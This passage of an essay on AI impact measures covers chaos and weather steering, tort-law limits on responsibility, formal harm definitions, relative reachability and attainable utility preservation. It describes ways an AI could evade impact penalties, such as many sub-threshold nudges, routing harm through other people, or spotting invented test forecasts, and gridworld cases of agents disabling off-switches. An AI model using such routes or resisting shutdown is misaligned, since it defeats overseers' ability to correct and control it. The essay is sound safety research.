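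The forecasts covered about 3 units of time, while each trial lasted 80. Over 80 units, an error in these equations grows by a factor of about 10³¹, so a controller that made only one nudge, at the start, would have needed about 31 more decimal places of accuracy than one that corrected the system repeatedly.

In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used small nudges to avoid extreme events in a larger model that they could only partly observe. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) added noise at every time step and recalculated the control each time. These are still toy models.

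Sawada and colleagues moved to a simulated tropical cyclone in a detailed weather model. Every hour for three days, their controller removed water vapour near the sea surface, using forecasts only one hour long. The storm weakened in five of the six versions they tried, all except the one that allowed the fewest interventions. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the ocean. But it had to cut evaporation there by roughly 25–50%, and the controller had measurements from every second grid point. Sawada and colleagues don't claim to have shown that cyclones are controllable.

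In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) changed the air at two or three sensitive places in a simulation of Hurricane Sandy, seven days before landfall, and the storm's track moved by about 322 kilometres. This required local warming of roughly 7–10°C, a far larger disturbance than a butterfly's wingbeat. Their simulator, Aurora, is a neural network, and the AI weather models that Selz and Craig tested did not reproduce the butterfly effect properly. The result is therefore weak evidence that a real hurricane would have moved that far.

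Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, argues that steering the whole atmosphere is infeasible. A controller can at best hold one region near a desired course for a while, because differences keep flowing in from outside. He estimates the time available as

T ≈ (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ)e_in / (b·e_out)]

Here λ is the rate at which differences grow outside the region, γ is the rate at which the controller removes them inside it, and b is the strength of the inflow. The actual and desired weather initially differ by e_in inside the region and e_out outside it. If outside differences double every day, a controller that removes differences ten times as fast gains only about 3.3 days. In 100 simulated pairs of courses from a simpler chaotic system, the time also varied greatly with the course the controller was trying to follow.

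Sawada concludes that the best targets differ from the natural course only inside the chosen region. It would therefore be easier for an AI to move one storm than to change the climate. Miyoshi and Sun have a similar aim for human weather control: to shift extreme rain to another place without affecting the global climate. An impact measure that recorded only the climate would not detect such a shift.

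### Can any intelligence predict enough?

AI Impacts argues that chaos puts a ceiling on some skills. People already play tic-tac-toe about as well as anyone can, while computers have beaten the best people at chess since 1997. In pinball, no player, however intelligent, can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns. An AI could still beat a human by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board.

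In a familiar kind of story about advanced AI, an AI locked in a box wins by saying something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that no human could follow. AI Impacts calls this sort of plan ridiculous because the chain would pass through chaotic systems. These may include human brains, since chaos in neurons typically limits prediction to less than a second.

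Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, add that better instruments can't remove the limit. Even if an agent knew everything that physics allows, quantum uncertainty about atoms would remain, and chaos would amplify it until it affected large objects. Unlimited computing power wouldn't supply the missing information.

Commenters replied that intelligence is for acting as well as predicting. One pointed out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can still control it, rather than forecasting a long series of bounces. Another called chaotic systems "steerable", because an agent with enough precision can control them indefinitely with very little force. A third agreed, "but only with ongoing intervention", and noted that other agents who react faster can undo the effect.

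The two sides disagree less than they seem to. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather by adjusting their methods every day, and the commenters don't show that anyone could choose a wingbeat today to produce a particular storm next year. Miyoshi and Sun's experiment supports both positions, because short forecasts were enough for control, but only with constant monitoring and repeated small adjustments.

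This rules out the most alarming version of the loophole in an impact measure, in which a single harmless-looking act secretly determines the distant future. The AI could still time one act to influence something a few days away, such as next week's storm, or keep making small corrections for years. Those corrections would require sensors, a good model and a way to act near its target. A data centre that gives off heat in one fixed place is a poor tool for this, but an AI that runs thousands of buildings or advises millions of people would have far more opportunities.

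### Penalise the effects, or look for the aim?

In a 2019 forum discussion, Krakovna agreed with Filan that butterfly effects are a major problem for impact measures, and she saw two ways around it. Designers could learn to distinguish these effects from others and treat them as part of what would have happened anyway. Or they could calculate impact with a weak model of the world that doesn't capture butterfly effects. People have such a model, since nobody can predict whose birth their route to work will bring about. But she wasn't sure that designers should exempt butterfly effects at all, because an AI, unlike a person, could cause them on purpose and channel its impact through them. Filan replied that his hurricane case illustrated this. Turner disagreed with the discussion's starting point, because he regards separate "effects" as fuzzy mental constructs that an impact measure shouldn't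 be built on.

If an impact measure exempts all butterfly effects, an AI can use them to steer events without penalty. Calculating the penalty with a weak model helps only if the AI also plans with that model. If the AI plans with a better model, it may be 99% sure that a certain act will send the hurricane into a city, while the chance is still 1% under the weak model and the penalty stays at zero. If the AI plans with the weak model too, it can't steer events this way, but it also can't foresee many of the accidents that its designers want it to avoid.

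Comparing predictions closes much more of the loophole, provided that the AI uses the same model for planning and for the penalty. The AI can prefer one act to another because of where the storm will land only if its own model gives the two acts different probabilities, and the penalty then registers the difference. Let V be the number of points between the best and worst outcomes for the AI. Then

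|E[value given the act] − E[value given the baseline]| ≤ V × total variation

If the penalty is more than V points per unit of total variation, the AI can't gain by changing these probabilities. A penalty this large may also stop useful work, and it still covers only the variables the designer included.

Depending on its details, the penalty formula can still miss steering done in small steps. Suppose the designer ignores any change in probability below one percentage point to filter out noise. A hundred nudges of 0.9 points each could then raise a city's risk by 90 points without penalty. This is plausible because Miyoshi and Sun found that when nudges were small, even those that failed to prevent a change of direction on their own were essential to long-term control.

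An agent that makes repeated corrections can also avoid a penalty that measures only effects in the distant future. In the digit system, suppose the penalty uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares one nudge followed by idleness with idleness alone, and is calculated only from the first decimal a hundred steps later. The chance of a 7 is 0.1 either way, so no nudge is penalized. But by nudging repeatedly, the agent keeps the first decimal at 7 forever. To penalize this, the designer has to include the near future as well or compare the agent's whole policy with inaction. The policy comparison would show the chance of a 7 rising from 0.1 to 1.

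A designer can instead deny the AI the information or precise timing it needs to steer events. Without weather data, it can't aim a storm. A separate device could also add random delays to its actions, which would spoil plans that depend on exact timing. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post suggested that people could similarly resist small manipulations by basing some decisions on randomness that the AI can't influence. In the digit system, random pushes of up to 0.001 at each step make the first decimal unpredictable after about three steps. An AI that can keep making corrections could still overcome these random pushes by pushing harder, so randomness protects better against one well-timed act than against continuous control.

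Filan was most excited about methods that would examine an AI's internals to find out whether it is deliberately optimising for a part of the world that it isn't supposed to care about, such as who will be alive in the distant future. This approach would let the AI move storms by accident but not on purpose, even if the act and the storm were the same in both cases. Many legal systems also treat intended harm differently from accidents. The approach would also cover variables that the designer had forgotten to list. But Filan warned that it might require several philosophical advances, on what it means for a thought to refer to something in the world and on what optimisation is.

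Watching the weather would be a poor way to detect this kind of steering. If the AI raised a city's yearly risk of a storm strike from 1% to 2%, it would cause about one extra strike in a century, which is too few to detect from the city's storm record. Even for openly announced interventions, Huang and colleagues expect to need large sets of simulations, with and without the nudge, to work out its effect.

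Testing the AI's choices is more promising. Designers could give it two equally efficient times to start the pumps, along with an invented forecast in which the earlier time sends a storm to a city. They could then repeat the test with a forecast in which the later time does so. An AI whose only goal is cooling should choose the same time in both tests. If its choice changes, the storm is affecting its decision, though its aim may be to spare the city. An AI that recognises the forecasts as invented could also choose the same time in both tests, even if a real forecast would change its choice.

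## Can the law's limits on responsibility serve as a model?

Courts don't hold people responsible for everything that follows from their acts. H2O's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, a chapter of an online casebook for law students, opens with Ray Bradbury's story about a time traveller who steps on a prehistoric butterfly and changes the world. Its everyday example is Dante, who carelessly backs into a surgeon's car. He has to pay for the car and perhaps for her lost income that day. But her patient may also die because an intern treats him instead, leaving his wife a widow. An impact measure that compares actual outcomes would count all these effects, so a designer might want to copy the rules courts use to limit responsibility.

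American courts decide in two steps whether someone is responsible for a harm. They first ask whether the person's conduct was a *factual cause*. *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010) quotes the definition in §26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs by the American Law Institute. Conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Lawyers call this the "but for" test, and it makes Dante a cause of the patient's death. Courts then ask whether he should be held responsible for that death. This step is traditionally called *proximate cause*, although the responsible person's act is often not the nearest cause in time or space. The Restatement calls it "scope of liability".

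The but-for test alone leads straight to the butterfly-effect objection, so an impact measure would need a version of the second step.

### A lorry and a low bridge

Suppose an AI plans routes for a delivery company. The main road is jammed, so it sends a lorry down a side road, although its map shows a bridge that is too low for the lorry. Consider four possible accidents:

- The lorry hits the bridge, and falling stones injure a cyclist.
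- A tree falls on the lorry before it reaches the bridge and injures the driver.
- The lorry hits the bridge, and fireworks in an unmarked parcel explode. A window breaks 300 metres away and cuts a woman inside.
- The lorry delays a motorist by ten seconds. Six months later, people across the region are in slightly different places as a result, and a car kills a pedestrian who would otherwise have crossed safely.

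The but-for test attributes all four injuries to the AI. Courts have tried several ways of narrowing the list.

Dockworkers in *In re Polemis & Furness, Withy & Co* (1921) carelessly knocked a board into a ship's hold. The board struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have expected the spark, though some damage to the ship was foreseeable. The English Court of Appeal still held the charterers liable for the whole loss, almost £200,000. Lord Justice Scrutton reasoned that once an act is careless, the exact damage need not be foreseeable, as long as it is directly traceable to the act and not due to independent causes.

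A penalty based on this rule would count the cyclist and the woman at the window, but not the driver under the tree. It would probably leave out the pedestrian too, because so many other people's decisions came in between. But an independent cause is hard to define. In a chaotic system, the effect of a small push mixes with everything else at every step, and there is no point at which other causes take over.

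**Foreseeability.** In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called The Wagon Mound after the ship involved, the Privy Council rejected the rule in Polemis and asked instead whether a reasonable person should have foreseen the kind of damage that occurred. The ship had spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire at a dock. The trial judge found that the charterers could not reasonably have known that it would burn on water. The oil had also congealed on the dock's slipways, which was slight but direct damage. The Privy Council thought it unjust to make someone pay for a grave, unforeseeable loss because the same act had caused a trivial, foreseeable one.

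This rule counts the cyclist but not the woman at the window, since nobody had reason to expect an explosion. It counts the driver only if there was reason to expect falling trees, such as a gale warning. The result depends heavily on how broadly the designer defines a "kind" of damage. If "road accident" is a kind, the penalty counts the pedestrian after all, because everybody foresees road accidents. The designer faces the same problem in choosing how coarsely to describe the world.

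**Foreseeable victims.** In *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. Co.* (1928), a railway guard pushed a passenger onto a moving train and dislodged his parcel of fireworks. They exploded, and the shock knocked over scales that injured Helen Palsgraf further along the platform. Chief Judge Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals held that even if the guard had wronged the passenger, he had not wronged her, because nothing about the parcel suggested any danger to someone standing there. An impact penalty based on this rule would count harm only to people whom the act visibly endangers, which includes the cyclist and the driver but not the woman or the pedestrian.

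Judge Andrews dissented. He thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone, so courts must limit responsibility for consequences in some other way. He compared an act to a stone thrown into a pond, which alters the pond's history "to all eternity". Courts stop tracing the consequences at some point for reasons of convenience and rough justice, which he called "practical politics" rather than logic.

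Under the scope-of-the-risk rule in §29 of the Restatement, people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. Sending the lorry down the side road was careless because the lorry might hit the bridge. The cyclist's injury results from that risk, but the driver's does not.

A Pennsylvania court dealt with a similar accident in 1899, when a tree fell on a tram that was breaking the speed limit. At a lower speed the tram would have been somewhere else when the tree fell. The court treated this as chance, since speeding doesn't make a tree more likely to fall on a tram. This reasoning is relevant to the butterfly effect because small disturbances often affect people's lives by changing the timing of events. The US Supreme Court said more generally, in a 2014 case quoted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, that proximate cause excludes results so loosely connected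 to the conduct that they are "mere fortuity".

A designer could write the §29 rule as

R = Σ [p_h(a) − p_h(0)] × L_h

The sum covers only the hazards h that make it careless to take action a. For each hazard, p_h(a) is the chance of harm if the AI takes the action, p_h(0) is the chance if it doesn't, and L_h is the size of the loss. If the chance of a bridge strike rises from 0 to 0.5 and the loss is 100, R is 50. Falling trees and accidents months later add nothing to R.

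| When the penalty counts a harm | Cyclist | Driver | Woman at window | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would not have happened but for the act | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It followed directly (Polemis) | yes | no | yes | probably not |
| Its kind was foreseeable (The Wagon Mound) | yes | if trees were likely to fall | no | depends on the "kind" |
| The act visibly endangered the victim (Palsgraf) | yes | yes | no | no |
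| It came from the risk that made the act careless (§29) | yes | no | probably not | no |

In negligence law, an act must also have been careless before any of these tests apply. If the bridge had been high enough and the side road as safe as the main one, nobody would owe damages even for an ordinary collision. A penalty limited to careless acts would let an AI do everyday work, whereas a penalty on all change might not. But someone has to decide which acts are careless by weighing the risk against the reason for taking it.

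A low probability of harm does not by itself excuse taking a risk. Shipowners who lost property in the same Sydney fire sued separately and won in 1966, on evidence that the ship's engineer should have recognised a slight risk of fire. The possible damage was great, and preventing the spill would have cost nothing.

### When something else intervenes

Responsibility doesn't always end when another person or a force of nature contributes to the harm. In *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), wind blew a trampoline from a yard onto a country road, and a motorist crashed. A lower court had dismissed the claim against the owners without a trial, but the Iowa Supreme Court sent it back. The wind was an outside force, as in the tram case, but it was also the reason a loose trampoline was dangerous.

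The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounts a lower court's reasoning about a cab company's liability to an injured rescuer. The lower court reasoned that even a deliberate crime by someone else does not break the chain of causation if the crime was foreseeable and the harm was among the risks to be expected.

An impact penalty needs a similar rule. If the penalty stopped counting effects whenever another person acted, an AI could avoid it by getting people to do the damage. For example, it could send a lorry full of valuables to a street where it expects thieves, and treat the theft as their doing.

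### Fragile victims and intended harm

Courts make an exception to the foreseeability requirement for unusually vulnerable victims. Only the kind of injury has to be foreseeable, not its extent. In an English case reported in 1962, a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip. The burn triggered a cancer to which he was already predisposed, and he died three years later. The court held his employer liable for the death, even though only the burn was foreseeable.

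A penalty calculated in advance must therefore use the whole range of possible losses, not just the typical one. Suppose a jolt from the lorry would bruise 999 people in 1,000, a loss of 1 each, and kill the remaining one, a loss of 10,000. The expected loss per person is about 11 times the typical loss.

A nearly tied election resembles a fragile victim, because a small act can have an enormous effect. But the exception for fragile victims applies only if a wrongful act has already caused some foreseeable injury, so it can cover burning a worker but not serving a voter an ordinary breakfast.

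The other exception is for deliberate harm. Under §33 of the Restatement, a person who intentionally causes harm is liable for it even if it was unlikely. Cardozo's limit in Palsgraf likewise applied only to unintended injuries. A long causal chain is no defence either. The Privy Council wrote that it would be wrong for someone to escape liability for "indirect" damage if they foresaw the events that led to it.

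Suppose the AI benefits if a rival company's van crashes. It calculates that sending the lorry down a safe side road will start a series of traffic delays that raises the chance of a crash tomorrow from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. No ordinary person could foresee this, and the route doesn't look careless, so the penalty under the rules for accidents is zero. But under the intention rule, the AI is responsible for the crash. If the crash causes a loss of 100, the expected penalty is 0.0099 × 100, or about 1.

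As with a badly aimed hurricane, the AI expects to gain correspondingly little. If it would gain G points from a crash, the plan is not worthwhile when 100μ is more than G, however unlikely the crash. The rule therefore covers steering through chaos, no matter how many steps separate the act from the result. It doesn't penalise mere wishes, because §33 excludes harm whose risk the act did not increase.

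Designers would have to define intention carefully. A torts casebook from CALI, a publisher of law school teaching materials, explains that most intentional wrongs do not require an intent to injure. Someone who throws a ball for another person to catch intends the throw, even if the ball bruises the catcher's face. An AI intends nearly all its acts in this sense, so a penalty has to depend on whether it intended the consequence.

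The Restatement's definition of intent also includes knowing that a consequence is substantially certain. An AI that plans 100,000 journeys a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, knows to expect a death about every ten days. MacAskill and Mogensen's driver can also be almost sure that her trip to the supermarket will eventually cause deaths. If such knowledge counted as intent, the AI would be paralysed again. The Restatement's commentary avoids this by limiting the rule to harm to a particular person or a small group, so a manufacturer does not intend the injuries that it knows some of its many customers will suffer.

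### Whose foresight counts?

The Privy Council judged responsibility by what an ordinary person could foresee, because nobody can be expected to predict everything. "Who knows or can be assumed to know all the processes of nature?" the judges asked. An advanced AI might know far more of these processes than any person, which would weaken this reason for limiting its responsibility.

The law already has a rule for people with special knowledge. The Wagon Mound judgment discusses an 1872 case, Sharp v Powell, in which a man's servant illegally washed a van in the street during a severe frost. Ice had blocked a drain, so the water spread and froze, and a horse slipped and broke its leg. The employer was not liable because there was no evidence that he knew the drain was blocked. But the judge added that a person is liable for unusual consequences if he knows, or has reasonable means of knowing,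 that something is likely to cause them.

Applied to an AI, this would make it responsible for whatever an ordinary person would foresee, even if its own model did not predict it, and for anything else that it foresaw or could reasonably have found out. The AI would then have less reason to remain ignorant. If it refused a free storm forecast to keep its penalty low, it would still be responsible for what it would have learned from the forecast. This is an advantage over a penalty that depends only on what the AI believes.

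But the penalty would still grow with the AI's abilities. If designers prevented this by keeping to the human standard, the AI could exploit everything that people can't foresee, and only the intention rule would restrain it. It is also unclear what "reasonable means of knowing" requires of a machine that could run another million simulations before every decision. Courts judge a surgeon by what competent surgeons do, but there may be no comparable group of AIs. And no court has had to decide how a careful driver should act if she can foresee that every option, including staying at home, leads to a different person's death.

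### Judging before the event

A court considers one injury after it has happened. The judges in The Wagon Mound warned against hindsight, writing that "after the event even a fool is wise", but they still knew to ask about fire because a fire had already happened. An AI has to calculate its penalty before it acts, when any of countless harms might follow. The §29 formula depends on which hazards make an act careless. If designers have to list those hazards, they are again listing forbidden damage.

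Courts also rely on values that they don't reduce to a formula. Andrews gave hints for finding the proximate cause, including whether the act was a substantial factor, how many other causes intervened, and how remote the result was in time and space. But he thought there were "no fixed rules", and his example shows how arbitrary the limit can be. Under New York law at the time, if a careless railway set fire to a man's haystack and the fire spread to his house and his neighbour's, the man could recover damages but his neighbour could not.

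A designer could train a model to predict what a court would decide. The model would learn the judges' values along with their disagreements. Helen Palsgraf, for example, won at trial and on the first appeal, then lost the second by four votes to three. The model would also lack close precedents for acts that only an AI can perform.

The law also has a narrower purpose than an impact measure. Negligence law compensates people for wrongful injuries, so an AI that gradually bought up an entire industry by lawful means might not owe anyone compensation. Many designers want an impact measure to prevent this sort of change.

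O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose using the law more directly. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and refuse illegal orders. An agent could follow many of these laws without measuring its total effect on the world. But a duty to take reasonable care depends on what is foreseeable, so an agent bound by it would still need to know whose foresight counts.

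### Formal definitions of harm

Researchers have also tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to calculate. Richens and colleagues' 2022 paper *Counterfactual Harm* gives a formula for its comparison with a default action. If the AI takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm is

h = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

Here ā is the default action, y* is an outcome it might have produced, and U is the value of an outcome to the person affected. The probabilities take the actual outcome into account, so if the lorry's crash shows that ice had formed across the district, the calculation assumes ice on the main road as well. Cases in which the default would have been worse don't reduce the harm, because the formula takes the maximum with zero.

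Suppose the tree causes a loss of 100, and the lorry would almost certainly have been safe on the main road. The harm is then almost 100, though nobody could have predicted it. Averaging over possible outcomes before acting lets the AI treat the harm from this one accident as negligible, but it doesn't remove the harm from accidents that chaos moves from one person to another.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use a different definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). An act harms someone if it meets two conditions. The outcome must be worse than a *default utility*, a standard for how well off that person should normally be. The act, rather than some alternative, must also have caused this outcome rather than a better one. For example, a customer who was promised a parcel by Friday is not harmed when it arrives on Friday, even if another route would have brought it on Thursday.

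The companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), sets out three conditions for an act to cause an outcome. Both must have happened. Changing the act must change the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. And the cause must not include anything unnecessary.

Keeping variables fixed makes a difference when something else would have done the same damage. Suppose the diverted lorry is wrecked at the low bridge, but a landslide would have wrecked it on the main road. The basic formula of Richens and colleagues, which they use for simple cases with a single outcome variable, gives a harm of zero because the lorry would have been lost either way. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the diversion does cause harm, because the lorry would have been safe on the main road if we keep fixed the fact that the landslide did not hit it. Tort law is often in line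 with the basic formula here, and limits damages when an innocent cause would have done the same damage anyway.

Neither definition has an equivalent of proximate cause. If no variables are kept fixed, the second condition in *Quantifying Harm* is just the but-for test, and fixing some of them can only add causes. Under both definitions, the diversion therefore harms the pedestrian who dies six months later, as long as the causal model includes the connection. A designer could leave that connection out, much as judges decide where to stop tracing consequences, but an AI that builds its own model could put it back.

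## How do attainable-utility measures define impact?

All the measures described so far compare one course of events with another. Alexander Turner instead proposed comparing what an agent could still achieve if it acts with what it could still achieve if it does nothing. He started by asking what makes an event a big deal to someone, and concluded that the amount of physical change has little to do with it.

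### Why Turner gave up on world states

Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a lot to late commuters and hardly at all to anyone else, though the cars are in the same places for everybody. He also imagines someone shuffling stars that nobody can ever reach, which would move an enormous amount of matter without affecting anyone's plans. Losing one's keys can ruin a day even though it moves almost nothing.

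In another thought experiment, Turner predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to a person who had no idea what anything is made of. He infers that the sense of impact doesn't depend on a detailed description of the world. He also thinks other accounts of impact eventually lead back to his own, because people want to preserve vases, or access to certain states of the world, for what they can do or enjoy with them.

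These examples describe what people find important, which may not be what a designer should penalise. One commenter asked why Turner didn't start from cases where an AI does too much and look for what they have in common. Turner replied that people's intuitions here are clear and lead to the behaviour designers want from a low-impact AI. That claim needs evidence from agents that have such a penalty.

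Turner had proposed the penalty in a 2018 forum post under the name TurnTrout. He first defined "bad impact" as a decrease in people's ability to achieve their goals, then broadened this to define impact as any change in that ability. Because human goals are complicated, he substituted the agent's own ability to achieve various goals. Two earlier measures had already included part of this idea.

### Many standards for one world

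Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty based on many utility functions still compares worlds, but it compares how good they are instead of what they contain. Armstrong and Levinstein write it as

R = max |E(u′ | S, AI on) − E(u′ | S, AI off)|

Here u′ is any utility function in a large collection, S is any set of other facts about the world, and the maximum is taken over all choices of u′ and S. The facts matter because effects can cancel out on average. Suppose an AI raises the value of the future by 10 if next winter is cold and lowers it by 10 if the winter is mild, and the two are equally likely. The average change is 0, but when S includes "the winter is cold", the change is 10.

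This also brings back the butterfly effect problem. If S can include enough facts about the air, an AI that can work out their consequences will find that its waste heat determines where a hurricane strikes. The designer therefore has to limit the facts in S as well as the functions.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, could choose a set of functions that probably covers everything people might care about. Designers would add others in case they had overlooked something, and remove any that directly value the AI being on or off. They couldn't include every function that gives each exact world a value between 0 and 1, because one of those functions would give 1 to all the worlds with the AI on and 0 to the rest, which would make the penalty equal 1 for every act.

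### States that become harder to reach

*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues preferred, needs no list of human values. It first scores how easily an agent can get from a state x to a state y:

reach(x, y) = γⁿ

The number n is how many steps the best route takes, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. (If chance affects the route, the formula uses the average of γⁿ.) With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. With γ = 1, every state the agent can be sure of reaching scores 1. The penalty is the average loss over all states s:

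d = average of max[reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0]

Taking the maximum with zero counts only losses. For example, a robot in a small room has to reach a goal square. The top row of the table represents the row of squares along the north wall.

| north-west corner | robot | box | north-east corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | pillar | empty | goal |
| mat | empty | empty | empty |

The robot can push the box but can't pull it. The shortest route takes three steps and pushes the box into the north-east corner, where it will stay for good because the robot can't get behind it. Walking round the box takes seven steps.

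At the start, the robot can bring about 40 arrangements, because the box can be on any of the four squares along the north wall and the robot on any of the ten other free squares. Once the box is in the north-east corner, only ten remain. With γ = 1, the penalty is therefore 30/40, or 0.75, for the push and 0 for walking round. The simpler measure, which depends only on whether the robot can restore the baseline, would give the push the maximum penalty of 1.

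Relative reachability distinguishes a small loss from a large one, but its penalty can get close to its maximum long before the damage is complete. Suppose a shelf holds 100 vases and nothing else in the world can change. Breaking one vase rules out half of all combinations of broken and intact vases, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking ten gives a penalty of 0.999, and breaking all 100 gives practically 1. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, a robot that has already broken ten vases receives a penalty of only about 0.0005 for breaking the eleventh. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from people.

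### Attainable utility

Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures impact using goals instead of states. An auxiliary reward function is an extra goal that the agent doesn't pursue but uses to test its actions. The attainable utility for that goal is the best expected score the agent could get on it from its current situation. In *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, Turner says he took the idea from a theoretical model of an ideal agent. He didn't consider its similarity to the *Q-value*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, until months later.

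For a reward function Rᵢ, the Q-value of taking action a in state s is

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[Rᵢ(s, a) + γ × max Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers all the actions a′ available there. The formula adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of doing as well as possible on that goal from then on. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use Q-values to define the penalty, with ∅ for doing nothing:

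Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, added up over all auxiliary goals i

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the agent's task, and λ corresponds to μ in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the arbitrary units of the auxiliary goals.

In the example of the room with the box, suppose there are four auxiliary goals, each worth 1 point if it is met at the end of the day. The agent has plenty of time to achieve any one of them, and points are not discounted.

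| Auxiliary goal | Q if the robot waits | Q if it pushes the box | Q if it starts walking round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box on its present square | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Box in the north-west corner | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Box in the north-east corner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot on the mat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The scale is 4, so the push has a scaled penalty of 0.5. If the short route is worth 1 point and the long one 0.9, then at λ = 0.67 the short route scores about 0.67 after the penalty, so the robot takes the long one. It pushes the box only if λ is below 0.2.

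Even a step across the floor slightly changes how soon the robot could stand on the mat, and with discounting, that changes the value of arriving there. At γ = 0.996, which Turner and colleagues normally used, one step changes this value by about 0.4%. At γ = 0.5, one step would halve or double it. They found that low values of γ make the agent reluctant to move at all.

The 2018 post instead scaled the penalty using a device that would make one paperclip on request. The agent would measure every impact in multiples of the impact of using that device. Designers would give the agent a small budget of these units and gradually raise the budget until the agent did something useful.

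### Why gains count as well as losses

Attainable-utility measures penalise an agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, which seems odd. Turner and colleagues justify this by treating the design of a reward function as a repeated game, in which the designers write a reward, see what goes wrong and correct it. The agent should therefore remain able to pursue the correct goal once it is given that goal, and the designers must remain able to make the correction. An agent that hides from the designers before they can switch it off has more abilities than it would if it were off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

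In an example from the TurnTrout post, an agent thinks there is a 95% chance that a person will shut it down. Disabling the off-switch raises its chance of achieving each auxiliary goal by 0.95. One unit of impact is 0.5 and the budget is one unit, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 1.9, more than any plan in the example can gain. The penalty for shutting itself down is only 0.1, because the agent expected to lose its abilities anyway. Naiff and Goel consider it an added benefit that such an agent also has less reason to accumulate power or improve itself.

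In a reply to the post, Krakovna wrote that a penalty on gains could also severely limit an agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires. A shutdown button might be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. The penalty is the same in both cases, so the agent needs more information to tell them apart.

### Why one step of waiting isn't enough

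AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline so that the agent has no reason to undo its own useful work and waiting always has a penalty of zero. But comparing only one step can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut down permanently unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives it 1 point for every step it stays on. If it disables the switch now, the Q-value is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. If it waits one step, the Q-value is 249, because it can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch now is 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250.

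The error arises because a Q-value is calculated as if the agent will do its best for the auxiliary goal from the next step onwards, which here means disabling the switch. In Turner and colleagues' remedy, the agent simulates several steps of waiting, with and without the action, before it calculates the attainable utilities. Without the action, the agent is off by the end of the wait, so disabling the switch gets a large penalty. A vase placed on a moving belt requires the same remedy. Krakovna and colleagues extended the comparison to every later step, with less weight on distant ones.

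### Choosing the auxiliary goals

The 2018 version used every goal a computer could in principle evaluate, which no real agent can do. Turner and colleagues instead generated goals at random, giving each state a number between 0 and 1. They normally used 30 of these goals, but five were enough for good behaviour in their small worlds. This worked even though the goals contained no information about side effects.

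In the room example, with little discounting, the best plan for a random goal is to reach the highest-scoring arrangement and stay there. Pushing the box into the north-east corner removes 30 of the 40 arrangements, so there is a 75% chance that it removes the best one. With five random goals, the chance that all five best arrangements remain available is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. Because a major loss of options affects most goals at once, Turner and colleagues expect that protecting random goals will also protect the unknown correct one.

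Designers can also choose goals related to the agent's work. Turner and colleagues imagine training a factory robot first to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. If it later got a more ambitious task, the Q-values it had already learned would make it careful with vases, floors and machines. Designers need some judgement to choose these goals, but they don't have to list every possible accident.

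### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In each of up to 20 steps, the agent could move in one of four directions or wait. It earned 1 point for finishing its task. Causing the side effect took 2 points off a score hidden from the agent.

- In Options, the direct route pushes a crate into a corner.
- In Damage, a person is pacing across the route.
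- In Correction, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. It should accept this, even though it then can't reach the goal.
- In Offset, the agent has to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and shouldn't put it back afterwards.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent shouldn't block it.

They also changed one feature of AUP at a time to find out which ones mattered.

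| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| AUP | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP with one-step comparison | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
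| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
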